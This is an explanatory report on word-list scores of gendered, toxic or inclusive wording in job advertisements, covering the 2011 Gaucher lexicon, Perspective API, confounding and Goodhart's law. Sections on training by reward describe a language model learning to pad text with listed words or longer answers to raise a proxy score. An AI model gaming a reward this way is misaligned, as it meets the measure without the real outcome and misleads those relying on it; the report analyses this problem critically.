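# Rewriting text to score well on word-list measures of inclusivity, toxicity and tone

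## How word-list scores work and how systems rewrite text to raise them

Organisations often judge the tone of a text by counting words in it. An employer can paste a job advertisement into a free web page to check whether its wording leans "masculine" or "feminine". Investors count negative words in company reports, and news sites have for years used software to rate readers' comments for rudeness. People who receive a score tend to want to improve it, so other programs, and lately language models, rewrite a text until its score improves.

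A lexicon, or word list, is a fixed list of words or word stems that assigns each entry to a category such as "masculine" or "negative". A word-list score is a number that a program computes from how many listed words a text contains, usually relative to the text's length or to a second list. People mostly use the score as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for something that matters but is hard to measure. The outcome is the real-world effect that the proxy stands for, such as who applies for a job. Optimisation means changing a text, or a model that writes texts, to raise a score, or to lower it if the list contains unwanted words.

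People can easily mistake a word-list score for the outcome it stands in for. Compono's *Gender Decoder for Job Ads*, a free checker from a vendor of hiring software, comes with a warning that a strongly coded advertisement narrows the pool of applicants before the first CV arrives. But the checker only counts words in the advertisement and uses no data on applicants, so its score doesn't show whether removing the coded words widens the pool. The same gap between score and outcome exists wherever people use such scores. The question for the rest of this report is when a better score means a better outcome.

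### From list to number

Most checkers for job advertisements derive from a list in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) compiled its 42 masculine-coded and 40 feminine-coded entries from earlier psychological inventories of traits. These entries match stereotypes of men ("competitive") or women ("supportive") without naming a gender. Recruiters took an interest because women in the experiments found jobs less appealing when the advertisements used many masculine-coded words.

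To score a text with such a list, a program splits the text into words and compares each with the entries. Some entries are whole words, like "gentle". Others are stems ending in an asterisk, which match any word that starts with those letters. Compet* matches "compete" and "competitive", but also "competent" and "competency", because the program compares only letters. Typing errors in the list also affect matching. The 2011 appendix spells "impulsive" as "implusive", so a program that used the list exactly as printed would miss the correctly spelled word.

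The system then counts the matches, normally adding one for each, including repeats. Longer texts tend to contain more matches, so most systems normalise the count. Gaucher and colleagues divided it by the total number of words, so a masculine score of 1.5% means that 1.5% of the words in the advertisement were on the masculine list. In a sample of 493 Canadian job advertisements, they found an average of 0.83% masculine and 0.63% feminine words, or roughly four masculine words and three feminine ones in a 500-word advertisement. With counts this small, one or two words can change the scores noticeably.

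Many public tools don't divide by length and instead label an advertisement by the difference between the two counts. Compono calls an advertisement "balanced" when the counts are equal, "coded" when they differ by three to five, and "strongly coded" when they differ by six or more. It treats a difference of one or two as a subtle lean. In *Understanding Gender-coded Wording in Job Postings with Word-vectors and BERT*, a Stanford student project, Ji describes a software package that also compares the counts. It has five labels and calls an advertisement neutral only when the two counts are equal.

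None of these settings comes from the psychology experiments, which compared advertisements written to be masculine or feminine and did not establish how to count and weigh words in any given text. In *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022) ran four German-market tools over about 160,000 advertisements and found that each setting had a considerable effect on the result.

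### Three lists in use

Gender Decoder is the best-known tool to use the 2011 research. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Decoding Gender*, Kat Matfield built it over a weekend after reading a blog post that suggested screening advertisements by hand. The University of Oregon's guide *What is Gender Decoder for Job Ads?* says the tool mainly counts masculine and feminine words, and recommends it for spotting unconscious bias and drawing a broader response from applicants.

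The tool's list differs a little from the published one. It adds "battle", "champion" and "fearless" to the masculine words and "collab", "share" and "inclusive" to the feminine ones. An employer who adds "We are an inclusive workplace" to an ad therefore gains a feminine point for "inclusive", whatever the workplace is like. *Gender Decoder for tech job ads*, a remake in English and Swedish, has nearly the same list.

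LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has a much wider scope. James Pennebaker and fellow psychologists released the first version in 1993 to study emotion and thinking in speech and writing. They gathered words from sources such as thesauri and emotion questionnaires, and several experts rated which categories each word belonged to. A word can belong to more than one category. Mihaljević and colleagues give the example of "cries", which counts towards sadness, negative emotion and verbs. The 2022 edition has over 100 categories and, for most of them, reports the share of a text's words in each. Users can also load their own lists. Gaucher and colleagues did their counting this way, adding a "masculine" category because LIWC had none.

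Researchers now use these counters to study language models as well as people. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) uses LIWC shares to see which kinds of wording in a job advertisement are associated with a model recommending a man or a woman. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares LIWC averages for texts before and after three language models rewrote them. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counts German "agentic" words (assertive, ambitious) and "communal" words (warm, cooperative) in résumés that language models wrote, and reports no broad difference between résumés for men and for women. These studies measure word counts without trying to change them.

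Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, finance professors at Notre Dame, created the finance list to replace a general-purpose Harvard dictionary that researchers were using to measure negative tone in company reports. The dictionary's negative words included "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice", which in an annual report is usually part of "vice president". In 2011 they estimated that almost three quarters of the negative words the dictionary picked up were not negative in a financial setting. A list that works for one kind of text can therefore count mostly irrelevant words in another. Their replacement has more than 2,000 words, including "loss", "impairment" and "litigation". The basic score is again the number of negative words divided by the total number of words in the report.

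### Scoring an advertisement by hand

The following two sentences are an invented advertisement, much denser in coded words than a real one would be:

> We are looking for an ambitious analyst to lead our pricing team in a competitive market. You will be responsible for quarterly forecasts and will make decisions independently.

The advertisement has 28 words. Six match published masculine stems: "ambitious", "analyst", "lead", "competitive", "decisions" and "independently". The only feminine match is "responsible", in the phrase "responsible for". Its stem, respon*, is on the feminine lists in both the 2011 appendix and Gender Decoder. The masculine score is 6 out of 28, or 21.4%, and the feminine score is 1 out of 28, or 3.6%. Because the advertisement has five more masculine words than feminine ones, it is masculine-coded under Compono's thresholds.

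Now a rewrite for the same post:

> We are looking for a dependable analyst to head our pricing team in a crowded market. You will be responsible for quarterly forecasts, with the support and trust to settle them yourself.

The rewrite replaces "lead" with "head" and "competitive" with "crowded", and settling the forecasts yourself still means deciding independently. The only masculine match left is "analyst", while "dependable", "responsible", "support" and "trust" make four feminine ones, so the verdict changes to feminine-coded. A reader might well find the second version friendlier, and applicants do learn something about the employer from "support and trust", if it is true. But the work is the same, and the only substantive change in what the employer asks for is dependability instead of ambition.

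"Responsible for" is a false match of an ordinary kind. In a job advertisement the phrase introduces a duty, and it says nothing about warmth or care. Mihaljević and colleagues mention "kind", which can mean "caring" or merely "type", and note that software can sometimes separate the two by checking whether the word is an adjective or a noun. A plain stem matcher makes no such check. This means that one can leave the original two sentences exactly as they were and add some office boilerplate at the end:

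> Pay depends on experience and childcare vouchers are available. Tell our support desk what kind of contract you want; it will respond within a week.

"Depends", "childcare", "support", "kind" and "respond" are five more feminine matches. The advertisement now has six of each and comes out as balanced.

| Version | Words | Masculine matches | Feminine matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 6 (21.4%) | 1 (3.6%) | masculine-coded |
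| Reworded | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 4 (12.5%) | feminine-coded |
| Original plus boilerplate | 53 | 6 (11.3%) | 6 (11.3%) | balanced |

The padding also nearly halves the masculine percentage without removing any masculine words. So a writer can exploit both ways of normalising by adding text. Adding any words from outside a list lowers that list's share of all words, but added words narrow the gap between two lists' counts only if they come from the list with the lower count.

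The scoring also wrongly counts some phrases as masculine, such as "competitive salary" and "intellectual property". Ji ran the decoder package over 2,253 advertisements for data analysts, and it labelled 1,687 of them (about three quarters) masculine or strongly masculine. Because analy* is on the masculine list, these advertisements gain a masculine point each time they name the job, though employers may also write to data analysts in a masculine style.

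Copies of the list also differ. Compono's version lacks respon* and has analytical* where the original has analy*, although Compono presents its stems as exactly those in the research. On Compono's list, the first advertisement has four masculine matches and no feminine ones.

### A classifier in place of a list

Perspective API, from Google's sister unit Jigsaw, uses a trained model instead of a word list. Jigsaw collected online comments, asked people to label which were toxic, roughly meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a discussion, and trained the model to predict those labels. For a new comment, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. The model learned its weights from the labelled examples rather than having them set by hand, and it can take some account of the words around an insult.

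A toxicity score from a trained model still belongs with the word lists. Swear words and insults are among the best predictors of which comments people disliked, so a model trained on a large set of labelled comments learns to rely on them. Changing a few words can then change the score a lot without changing the attitude behind the comment. Someone rewriting a comment to improve its toxicity score is in much the same position as someone rewriting an advertisement to suit a word list, except that they can't see which words matter and have to find them by trial and error.

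In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that the service's last day will be 31 December 2026 and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this sort. The service's scores will remain in years of published research.

### What does the rewriting

Some rewriting methods optimize a score much harder than others. A method optimizes harder when it scores more alternative wordings and when other criteria have less influence on which wording it keeps.

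A person using a checker optimizes for the score least. The writer knows what the job involves, sees the coded words, tries a few replacements and stops when the result reads well enough. Compono sensibly advises users to keep coded words that carry information and replace those that are filler, which requires a person who can tell the difference. But a writer whose manager insists on a "balanced" verdict may also add a mention of childcare vouchers to get it.

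Automatic substitution produces a first draft without the writer's judgement. *gendertext* (Ayon and Adrita, 2026), a package for the statistics language R, lists 208 gendered terms with a neutral alternative for each. It covers words that name a gender, such as "chairman", rather than coded ones. One function reports the share of gendered words in a text and another replaces them using the same dictionary, so the score should be close to perfect after one pass, however the text reads. The package does not adjust the grammar, so "he" becomes "they" but the verb stays singular. Its documentation describes the neutral share as a proxy and the rewriter as a drafting aid.

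Coded words are harder to swap, since a job may call for ambition and no neutral synonym may exist. *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation* (Hu, Alshehabi Al-Ani and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes keeping most such words and offsetting them with words of the opposite coding. The method classes each listed word as strongly masculine, weakly masculine, weakly feminine or strongly feminine, based on how far it lies along the line from "she" to "he" in a word embedding. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a position in a mathematical space based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text.

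They then gave 100,000 real job advertisements a bias score, which combined a comparison of the two word counts with a measure from the embedding, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from the four counts:

score = −0.144 + 0.158 × (strongly masculine) + 0.007 × (weakly masculine) − 0.182 × (strongly feminine) − 0.144 × (weakly feminine)

A positive score means masculine wording and a negative score means feminine wording. An advertisement with four strongly masculine words, five weakly masculine words, one strongly feminine word and one weakly feminine word scores about 0.20. Adding one more strongly feminine word lowers the score almost to zero.

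The algorithm makes this adjustment for all four counts together. It treats each count as a random quantity centred on its current value in the advertisement, draws many combinations for which the formula gives exactly zero, and averages them, giving more weight to combinations close to the original. The averages, rounded to whole numbers, are how many words of each group the text should contain.

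Under the formula, an advertisement with no coded words scores −0.144, which counts as slightly feminine, and it needs about one strongly masculine word to become neutral. One weakly feminine word cancels about twenty weakly masculine ones. Readers are unlikely to react in those proportions. Hu and colleagues suggest that masculine words get small weights because job advertisements use them so widely. In that case, the weights would reflect word use in the collection of advertisements more than readers' responses.

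The fitted score's average distance from zero fell from 0.41 to 0.06, and from 1.24 to 0.07 among advertisements that started above 0.75. A large drop was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm sets this score to zero. The formula also accounts for only a little under half of the variation in the bias score it was meant to predict. The study includes no data on applicants and no rewritten text, since in 2022 the team knew of no suitable way to turn the recipe back into prose. A current language model could do that easily.

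A prompt can also ask a language model in ordinary words to be inclusive, without mentioning a word list. Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-3, now a historical system, in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*. They generated advertisements for 15 jobs, from plumber to nurse, using nine neutral prompts and nine that mentioned diversity or asked for unbiased text. Their score averaged four word-count measures of male-leaning language, each as a share of all words. Across some 5,400 advertisements per condition, the diversity prompts lowered the score by a negligible 1.3%.

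That result has at least two possible explanations, and the score is not enough to distinguish them. GPT-3 may have been bad at following the instruction, in which case a modern model would do better, especially with the word list in its prompt. Or GPT-3 may have made the advertisements more welcoming in ways that the lists do not measure.

Training a model on the score optimizes for it most strongly. Borchers and colleagues did a mild version of this by fine-tuning GPT-3 (continuing its training) on the tenth of real advertisements for each job that scored lowest on their measure, 127 in all. The new advertisements scored 41.8% below the GPT-3 baseline. Fine-tuning on all the real advertisements lowered the score by 17.1%, and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring tenth raised it by 9%, so selecting by score clearly had an effect of its own. Some of the drop may be due to length, because the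 score divides by length and advertisements averaged 260 words after fine-tuning, up from 82, with salaries and lists of duties filling the space. But length can hardly be the main cause, since the model fine-tuned on the highest-scoring advertisements scored higher, and therefore worse, than the baseline.

The larger problem is that Borchers and colleagues used the same score to choose the training examples and to grade the result. They acknowledge this and call for checks against independent measures. They also point out that the share of men and women among applicants would measure bias more accurately than any word count, and that their experiment provides no data on applicants.

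A stronger version uses the score as a reward in training. The model writes many texts, a program scores them without anyone having to read them, and each round of training makes the kinds of text that scored well more likely. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. It applies most strongly here because the process tries so many wordings and keeps whatever raises the score. A model trained this way could arrive at the support desk and the childcare vouchers without anyone having thought of them.

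## The case for rewriting: wording affects who feels welcome

People who favour rewriting job advertisements argue that readers guess from the wording who already works for the employer and whether they would fit in. If that is right, an employer can unintentionally put off capable women by describing an ordinary job in words that people associate with men. Choosing other words would then remove part of the problem at almost no cost.

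### From separate columns to coded words

Until the late 1960s, most American newspapers listed jobs for men and jobs for women in separate columns. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency responsible for enforcing the ban, ruled in 1965 that employers could keep using the columns, according to Voss (2019), in *Help Wanted*. The National Organization for Women picketed and eventually sued. According to The New Republic's *Help Wanted Female*, New York Times executives replied that mixed columns would leave fewer jobs for women because men would apply for them too. The EEOC reversed its position in August 1968. Under its new guideline, quoted in the Library of Congress' *Advertisements*, placing a job in a "male" or "female" column was itself an expression of preference.

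Publishers maintained that the columns were only a convenience. In October 1969 the Pittsburgh Press changed its headings from "Male Help Wanted" and "Female Help Wanted" to "Jobs – Male Interest" and "Jobs – Female Interest", but it kept sorting jobs by sex. In a notice, it told readers to assume that employers would consider both sexes. One Sunday in January 1970, an employment agency listed accountants at $10,000 in the male column and $6,000 in the female one. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city could forbid such columns. The majority reasoned that an employer who advertised in the male column was likely to discriminate against women.

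Gaucher and colleagues describe two experiments, published in 1973 by the psychologists Sandra and Daryl Bem, that tested whether the columns and labels put women off. In the first, people read advertisements for jobs such as lineman and stewardess. Some versions referred only to the sex that usually did the job, some to both sexes and some only to the other sex. Women were more interested in the male-dominated jobs when the text mentioned both sexes, and most interested when it mentioned only women. In the second, women rated real newspaper advertisements, either in sex-labelled columns or in a single alphabetical list. Male-dominated jobs appealed to them more in the single list, even though both groups saw a notice with the same assurance that the Pittsburgh Press gave its readers.

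Time's *Crossed Wires at Bell* reported that AT&T agreed in January 1973 to open every job to both sexes. Its Bell System had employed almost only women as operators and almost only men in better-paid skilled jobs. By then newspapers were abandoning their separate job-ad columns for men and women. In *NCWIT 2012 Summit*, a talk to people recruiting for technology companies, Kay (2012), one of the three psychologists behind the 2011 word list, said that for about 40 years people had assumed this solved the problem. Kay suspected that the old message had "gone underground" and that employers now conveyed it through words like "dominant" and "competitive".

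### The 2011 studies

Gaucher and colleagues first looked for the pattern in 493 real Canadian advertisements for 11 occupations, from plumber to administrative assistant. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated ones. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, or a little over one word in a 500-word advertisement. In a second sample, of 3,640 student placements at the University of Waterloo, the shares were 1.12% and 0.91%, a smaller difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly between the two groups of jobs in either sample.

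Gaucher and colleagues took this lopsided pattern as support for social dominance theory, which holds that institutions tend to preserve existing hierarchies between groups. They argued that if employers were just describing the people they saw in each job, advertisements for nurses should have contained more feminine words. This evidence is fairly thin, because when they used the exact share of men in each occupation instead of two broad groups, feminine words tended to be rarer where there were more men, and the result just missed statistical significance. The case for rewriting doesn't depend on the theory, though. Gaucher and colleagues think most employers use masculine wording without intending to exclude anyone.

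The experiments used a masculine and a feminine version of a short advertisement for each of six jobs. The masculine engineering advertisement described the employer as "a dominant engineering firm that boasts many leading clients", while the feminine one described "a community of engineers" who had "effective relationships" with satisfied clients.

In the first experiment, 43 psychology students each read six advertisements, three of each kind, and estimated how many women worked in the job and at the company. Their estimates were about six percentage points lower for the masculine versions. The job itself mattered much more. Estimates were about 40 points lower for engineers and plumbers than for nurses and administrative assistants.

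The next two experiments measured interest. In one, 63 women and 33 men rated the same six jobs. In the other, 118 women each read a single advertisement for a real estate agent, so that nobody could compare two styles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appealing the job was and how well they expected to fit in. The 118 women also rated whether they had the skills to do the job well.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Masculine wording | Feminine wording |
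|---|---|---|
| Women, six jobs: appeal | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| Women, six jobs: belonging | 3.98 | 4.31 |
| Men, six jobs: appeal | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| Men, six jobs: belonging | 4.23 | 3.99 |
| Women, one job: appeal | 3.86 | 4.34 |
| Women, one job: belonging | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Women, one job: own skill | 4.89 | 4.99 |

Masculine wording made the jobs less appealing to women, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first of these experiments and about four tenths in the second. The effect was no larger for engineering than for nursing.

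Men's reaction to gendered wording is uncertain. Gaucher and colleagues concluded that wording mainly affects women, but in the six-job experiment men's ratings of appeal moved slightly more than women's, in the opposite direction. With only 33 men the result wasn't statistically significant, and a further sample with 37 men showed no effect on them. Men's reaction matters because feminine wording could raise the share of women among applicants partly by putting men off.

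### Belonging rather than skill

There is little evidence that women liked the masculine versions less because the words made the work sound harder. In the real estate experiment, women rated their own skill almost the same under both wordings. A separate group of 73 people also saw no difference in how much skill and training the jobs required.

Gaucher and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of masculine wording on a job's appeal to women came through expected belonging. Masculine wording lowered expected belonging (a standardised coefficient of −0.19), and women who expected to belong less found the job less appealing (0.67). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of −0.13, about 60% of the total effect of −0.21. The estimate of the indirect effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to −0.01.

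The analysis also can't show which feeling came first. The researchers assigned the wording at random, but they could not assign the sense of belonging, and someone may expect to fit in at a job because they already like it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording changed both ratings, but weaker evidence that one change caused the other.

In the lack-of-fit model, which the psychologist Madeline Heilman published in 1983, people predict whether someone will succeed in a job by comparing what the job seems to require with what the person seems to be like. If a job seems to require toughness and people think of women as gentle, they expect a woman to do badly at it, and she may expect the same of herself. The 2011 results suggest a more social kind of misfit, in which the women thought they could do the work but were less sure that they would be among people like themselves.

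A room's decor seems to have a similar effect. In his talk, Kay described an experiment in a computer science building at Stanford, where women became less interested in computer science if the room had posters of science fiction and video games instead of art. People can take down a poster once someone points it out, but Kay considered wording more troublesome because hardly anyone notices it.

The lack-of-fit model applies to employers too. A study described in The Society Pages compared callback rates for equally qualified men and women. When advertisements for male-dominated working-class jobs stressed masculine attributes such as physical strength, employers called back 10% of the men and 5% of the women. Women who avoid such advertisements may therefore be right to expect that the employer will favor men.

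### Removing masculine words or adding feminine ones

Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, see coded advertisements as part of a wider pattern. A masculine default is a form of bias in which an organisation rewards traits associated with men or treats them as the standard, for example by asking every applicant for an "entrepreneurial spirit". Such wording can also misdescribe what the employer needs. A company that depends on collaboration may ask for "independent" and "competitive" people out of habit, and rewriting its advertisement would then make it more accurate as well as more welcoming.

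An employer can replace a masculine default with something neutral, such as "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas". Or the employer can keep it and add feminine language to balance it, which is enough for a public checker to rate the text "balanced". Cheryan and Muragishi suggest balancing where attempts to remove the masculine default have failed, and would like organisations to try different strategies and observe the effects.

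Gaucher and colleagues pointed out a risk in adding feminine words. An advertisement full of warmth may lead recruiters to look for warmth and mark down an assertive woman for not being nice enough. More women would apply, but some would be judged more harshly. For this reason, Kang and He recommend neutral replacements in *A fair hiring hack*, though they admit that perfect neutrality may be impossible.

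The 2011 experiments had no neutral version and no version that mixed the two kinds of words, so they can't show whether women preferred the feminine advertisements because the masculine words were gone, because the feminine words were there, or both. Some of the feminine versions also made the employer sound kinder, which would appeal to many people whatever they thought of the individual words. For example, the real estate firm's feminine version promised beginners that it would "help nurture and develop" their talents, while the masculine version offered to "facilitate the acquisition" of sales abilities.

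Explicitly welcoming women can also backfire, in a way that a word list can't detect. Kay presented then-unpublished experiments in which an equal-opportunity notice at the bottom of an engineering job advertisement made women less interested in the job. Kay's explanation was that the notice suggested the company had few women.

### A cheap edit and a checkable rule

The practical argument for rewriting is that even a small benefit is worth having if it takes almost no effort. Kay called rewriting "a very simple intervention". A chief executive who would resist hiring targets has little reason to object when a recruiter changes "analyze" to "understand", especially if the executive doubts that the change will do anything. The recruiter edits the advertisement once, and everyone who reads it sees the new wording. If an hour of editing brings in one more good applicant, the employer has gained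 a wider choice for an hour's wages. Kang and He present the edit as a first step towards larger reforms, such as redesigning how a company selects and promotes people, and say it is not a complete solution.

This argument works only if the rewrite does little harm. Besides the possible effects on men and on assertive women, Cheryan and Muragishi warn that people who join because of the new wording may feel misled when they find the old culture still in place. But they also say that new kinds of employees could join and gradually change the culture.

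The experiments are also a reason to use a list. When Gaucher and colleagues asked participants what had influenced their ratings, nobody mentioned the wording. If readers don't notice it and employers choose it without thinking, an instruction to "write inclusively" gives a recruiter little to act on. A list identifies particular words, and a manager can check whether they are still there. Kay offered to run companies' advertisements through his laboratory's word-counting program. But the experiments did not examine which words had the most influence, so they don't show which changes matter most.

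### What the early experiments left untested

The participants were students reading invented job advertisements. In their 2011 paper, Gaucher and colleagues measured how appealing the jobs sounded and recommended that later studies measure actual behaviour. They acknowledged that someone determined to enter a field might study the wording closely, or might ignore it and apply for everything. Real applicants also think about pay, location and whether they qualify.

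Experienced workers may also react differently from students. After Kay's talk, a woman in information technology said she would be less inclined to answer an advertisement with "support" in it than one with "direct" or "lead". Kay replied that the college-age women in the studies preferred "support", and suggested that women who had spent years in the industry might respond more like men.

The experiments differ most from ordinary practice in the amount of rewording. The masculine versions averaged 8.4% masculine words and the feminine versions 0.15%. That difference is about 30 times the gap between advertisements for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs in the first sample of real advertisements, and about nine times the change in Kang and He's edit for an investment firm, which cut masculine words from 1.52% to 0.6%.

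Gaucher and colleagues defend the strong wording by arguing that job seekers read dozens of advertisements, so repeated exposure to weaker wording may add up to a similar effect. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. If the effect shrank in proportion to the change in masculine words, an edit like the investment firm's would raise a job's appeal to women by about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale. An effect that small could still be worth an hour's work to a large employer, but experiments with about a hundred students could not detect it. Cheryan and Muragishi note that laboratory effects do not always appear in more complex settings, and they therefore consider the live job posting in He and Kang's 2025 research a major strength.

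## The case against: wording reflects causes that rewriting leaves alone

Critics of rewriting can accept that the laboratory results are real and still object that, for a real employer, the workplace shapes both the advertisement and who applies. An employer with long hours and few women on the staff will probably write a different advertisement from one with regular hours and a mixed staff, and it will also attract different people. A word-list score could therefore predict quite well who applies, even if changing the words would do nothing because the hours and the staff would stay the same.

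*Help Really Wanted?* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a small 1948 study which found that summer resorts in Ontario were more likely to discriminate against Jewish customers if their advertising used phrases like "restrictive clientele". A resort owner who deleted the phrase would have improved the advertisement's wording without changing the booking policy.

The wording of job advertisements can also reflect discrimination by employers. Burn, Button and colleagues (2020), in *Older Workers Need Not Apply?*, reused the advertisements from a correspondence study, in which researchers apply for real jobs with invented CVs and count the invitations to interview. The researchers had sent 40,223 applications to 13,371 positions in 12 US cities. For each position they invented one applicant aged about 30 and two aged about 50 or 65. The oldest applicants generally got fewer invitations.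 Burn, Button and colleagues then checked whether employers who passed over older applicants had also used language close to common stereotypes about older workers in their advertisements. For male applicants they often had, in phrases about health, personality and skill, but for women only language about personality predicted discrimination.

The applicants were invented, so an advertisement couldn't have put them off, and the link between wording and discrimination must come from the employers or the jobs. But wording was an inconsistent guide to them. It predicted less of the discrimination against older women than against older men, even though older women faced worse discrimination.

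### An example with two types of employer

In a hypothetical example, 100 employers each have the same number of applicants. Half expect long, unpredictable hours and half offer regular hours. Each advertisement's score is its number of masculine-coded words minus its number of feminine-coded words. Long-hours employers have an average score of 6, and women make up 30% of their applicants. Regular-hours employers have an average score of 0, and women make up half of their applicants. Within each group, employers' scores are one point above or below the average and their shares of women are five percentage points above or below, with no connection between the two.

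Across all 100 employers, the correlation between score and share of women is −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. In a straight-line fit, the share of women falls by three percentage points for each extra point of score. A consultant who assumed that the score causes this difference would tell a long-hours employer that cutting its score from 6 to 0 would raise its share of women from 30% to 48%.

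Every employer then rewrites its advertisement until it scores exactly 0. If wording has no effect of its own, women still make up 30% of applicants at one type of employer and 50% at the other. The score no longer correlates with the share of women among applicants, because every advertisement now has the same score.

Now suppose wording does have a modest effect, with each extra point of score lowering the share of women by half a percentage point, and the hours account for the rest of the gap. Before the rewrite, the two types have the same averages as in the first version, and the correlation is −0.86.

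| Employers | Score before | Women before | Score after | Women after, if wording has no effect | Women after, if wording has a modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours | 6 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 33% |
| Regular hours | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 3 | 40% | 0 | 40% | 41.5% |

With the modest effect, a long-hours employer gets 33 women in every 100 applicants instead of 30. That increase is worth an hour's editing, but it is a sixth of the increase the consultant promised.

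Nobody could tell the two versions apart from the original correlation. A researcher would have to compare employers of the same type, or change the wording at random. Even comparing employers of the same type would be hard here, because with the modest effect, long-hours employers who score 5 and 7 differ by one percentage point on average, while individual employers vary by five points either way.

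### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The correlation in the example broke down this way. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first, and independently.

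Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can go wrong. These often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. In *Language in job advertisements*, a study of 28.6 million UK advertisements, Hu, Denier and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of words that signal an inclusive workplace culture. The list includes "inclusive" and "supportive", but also "global", "growth" and "young". If a job board gave a badge to the highest-scoring advertisements, the badges would go to some welcoming employers and to many multinationals with growth targets.

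In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score is the true quality plus a random error, so a very high score usually reflects both good quality and a lucky error. If quality and error both follow bell curves of equal width, an advertisement that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points above average in quality. The job board should still prefer high scorers but expect less of them than their scores suggest. One may therefore doubt that this effect should be called Goodhart's law, as *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* does, especially since the score was just as noisy before anyone gave out badges.

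However, the mildness depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, then among the top scorers, a higher score goes with lower quality. An employer would produce such an error by pasting the same boilerplate, full of words on the list, into its advertisement five times.

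Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a text outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between score and outcome. Hu, Denier and colleagues capped their scores at the 3rd and 97th percentiles to limit the influence of unusual advertisements, so their estimates describe fairly ordinary texts. A program rewarded for family-friendly words could write an advertisement that mentions parental leave in every sentence, and the UK data are little help in predicting how applicants would respond.

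The two types of employer are an example of causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the proxy directly rather than by advancing the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a short summary of the four kinds of Goodhart, gives the example of a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Rewriting an advertisement fits one of Manheim and Garrabrant's three versions of causal Goodhart, metric manipulation, which they compare to a teacher improving a class's results by changing the grades.

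An employer could instead change the shared cause by making its hours regular. That would change both the advertisement and the applicants, although the score would then be a weaker guide to the remaining differences between employers. In the third version, someone changes a link between the goal and the proxy. A company does this if it gives all its advertisements to one copywriter, whose style then hides the differences between departments. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar risk, that models that predict human approval may learn to favour longer answers that are no better.

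Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. Burn, Firoozi and colleagues suggest that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission might flag firms for investigation if their job advertisements contain age stereotypes. *Stereotypes of older workers and perceived ageism in job ads* also suggests using wording to find employers who are likely to discriminate. Using the score to detect discrimination is sensible, since the wording is a symptom of it. But employers who turn away older applicants would have the strongest reason to clean up their wording, and they could do so while still turning people away. Under Campbell's version of the law, which fits this case best, the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

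### Wording and workforce in 28.6 million advertisements

Hu, Denier and colleagues tried to measure both how wording affects the workforce and how the workforce affects wording. They sorted job advertisements posted online between January 2018 and June 2023 into 189 groups by crossing 21 industries with nine broad occupations. They took each group's share of women and of racial minority workers from the official Labour Force Survey. The groups differ widely, with women holding about 1% of skilled trades jobs in construction and 87% of administrative jobs in education.

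Every advertisement got a score from 0 to 100 on six scales. Four scales ran from masculine to feminine and covered words that name a gender, personality words like those on the 2011 list, work roles ("stamina" against "people skills") and family life ("overtime" against "parental leave"). The other two measured language about equality, diversity and inclusion, one for formal policies and one for workplace culture. A word embedding let words with similar meanings count too.

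A simple correlation between these scores and the share of women would combine the effect of each on the other. Researchers can separate the two effects with an instrumental variable, which changes the supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. They then use only the part of the cause that varies with the instrument.

To estimate how wording affects the workforce, Hu, Denier and colleagues used the length of each advertisement and the square of that length, because longer advertisements contain more of the listed words. One equation predicts an advertisement's score from its length, and a second relates the share of women in that kind of job to the predicted score. To estimate how the workforce affects wording, they used the make-up of each industry and occupation in 2001–2002, which helps to predict today's workforce. They argue that this earlier make-up can hardly influence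 today's advertisements directly, because the Equality Act of 2010 and the move to online recruitment have made advertisement texts from that time unusable.

| Scale (higher is more feminine or more inclusive) | Change in women's share for one more point of score | Change in score for one more percentage point of women |
|---|---|---|
| Words naming a gender | −0.074 | −0.056 |
| Personality words | −0.260 | +0.283 |
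| Work roles | −0.096 | +0.197 |
| Family life | +0.313 | +0.084 |
| Inclusion policy | +0.102 (not significant) | −0.043 (not significant) |
| Inclusive culture | +0.072 | +0.165 |

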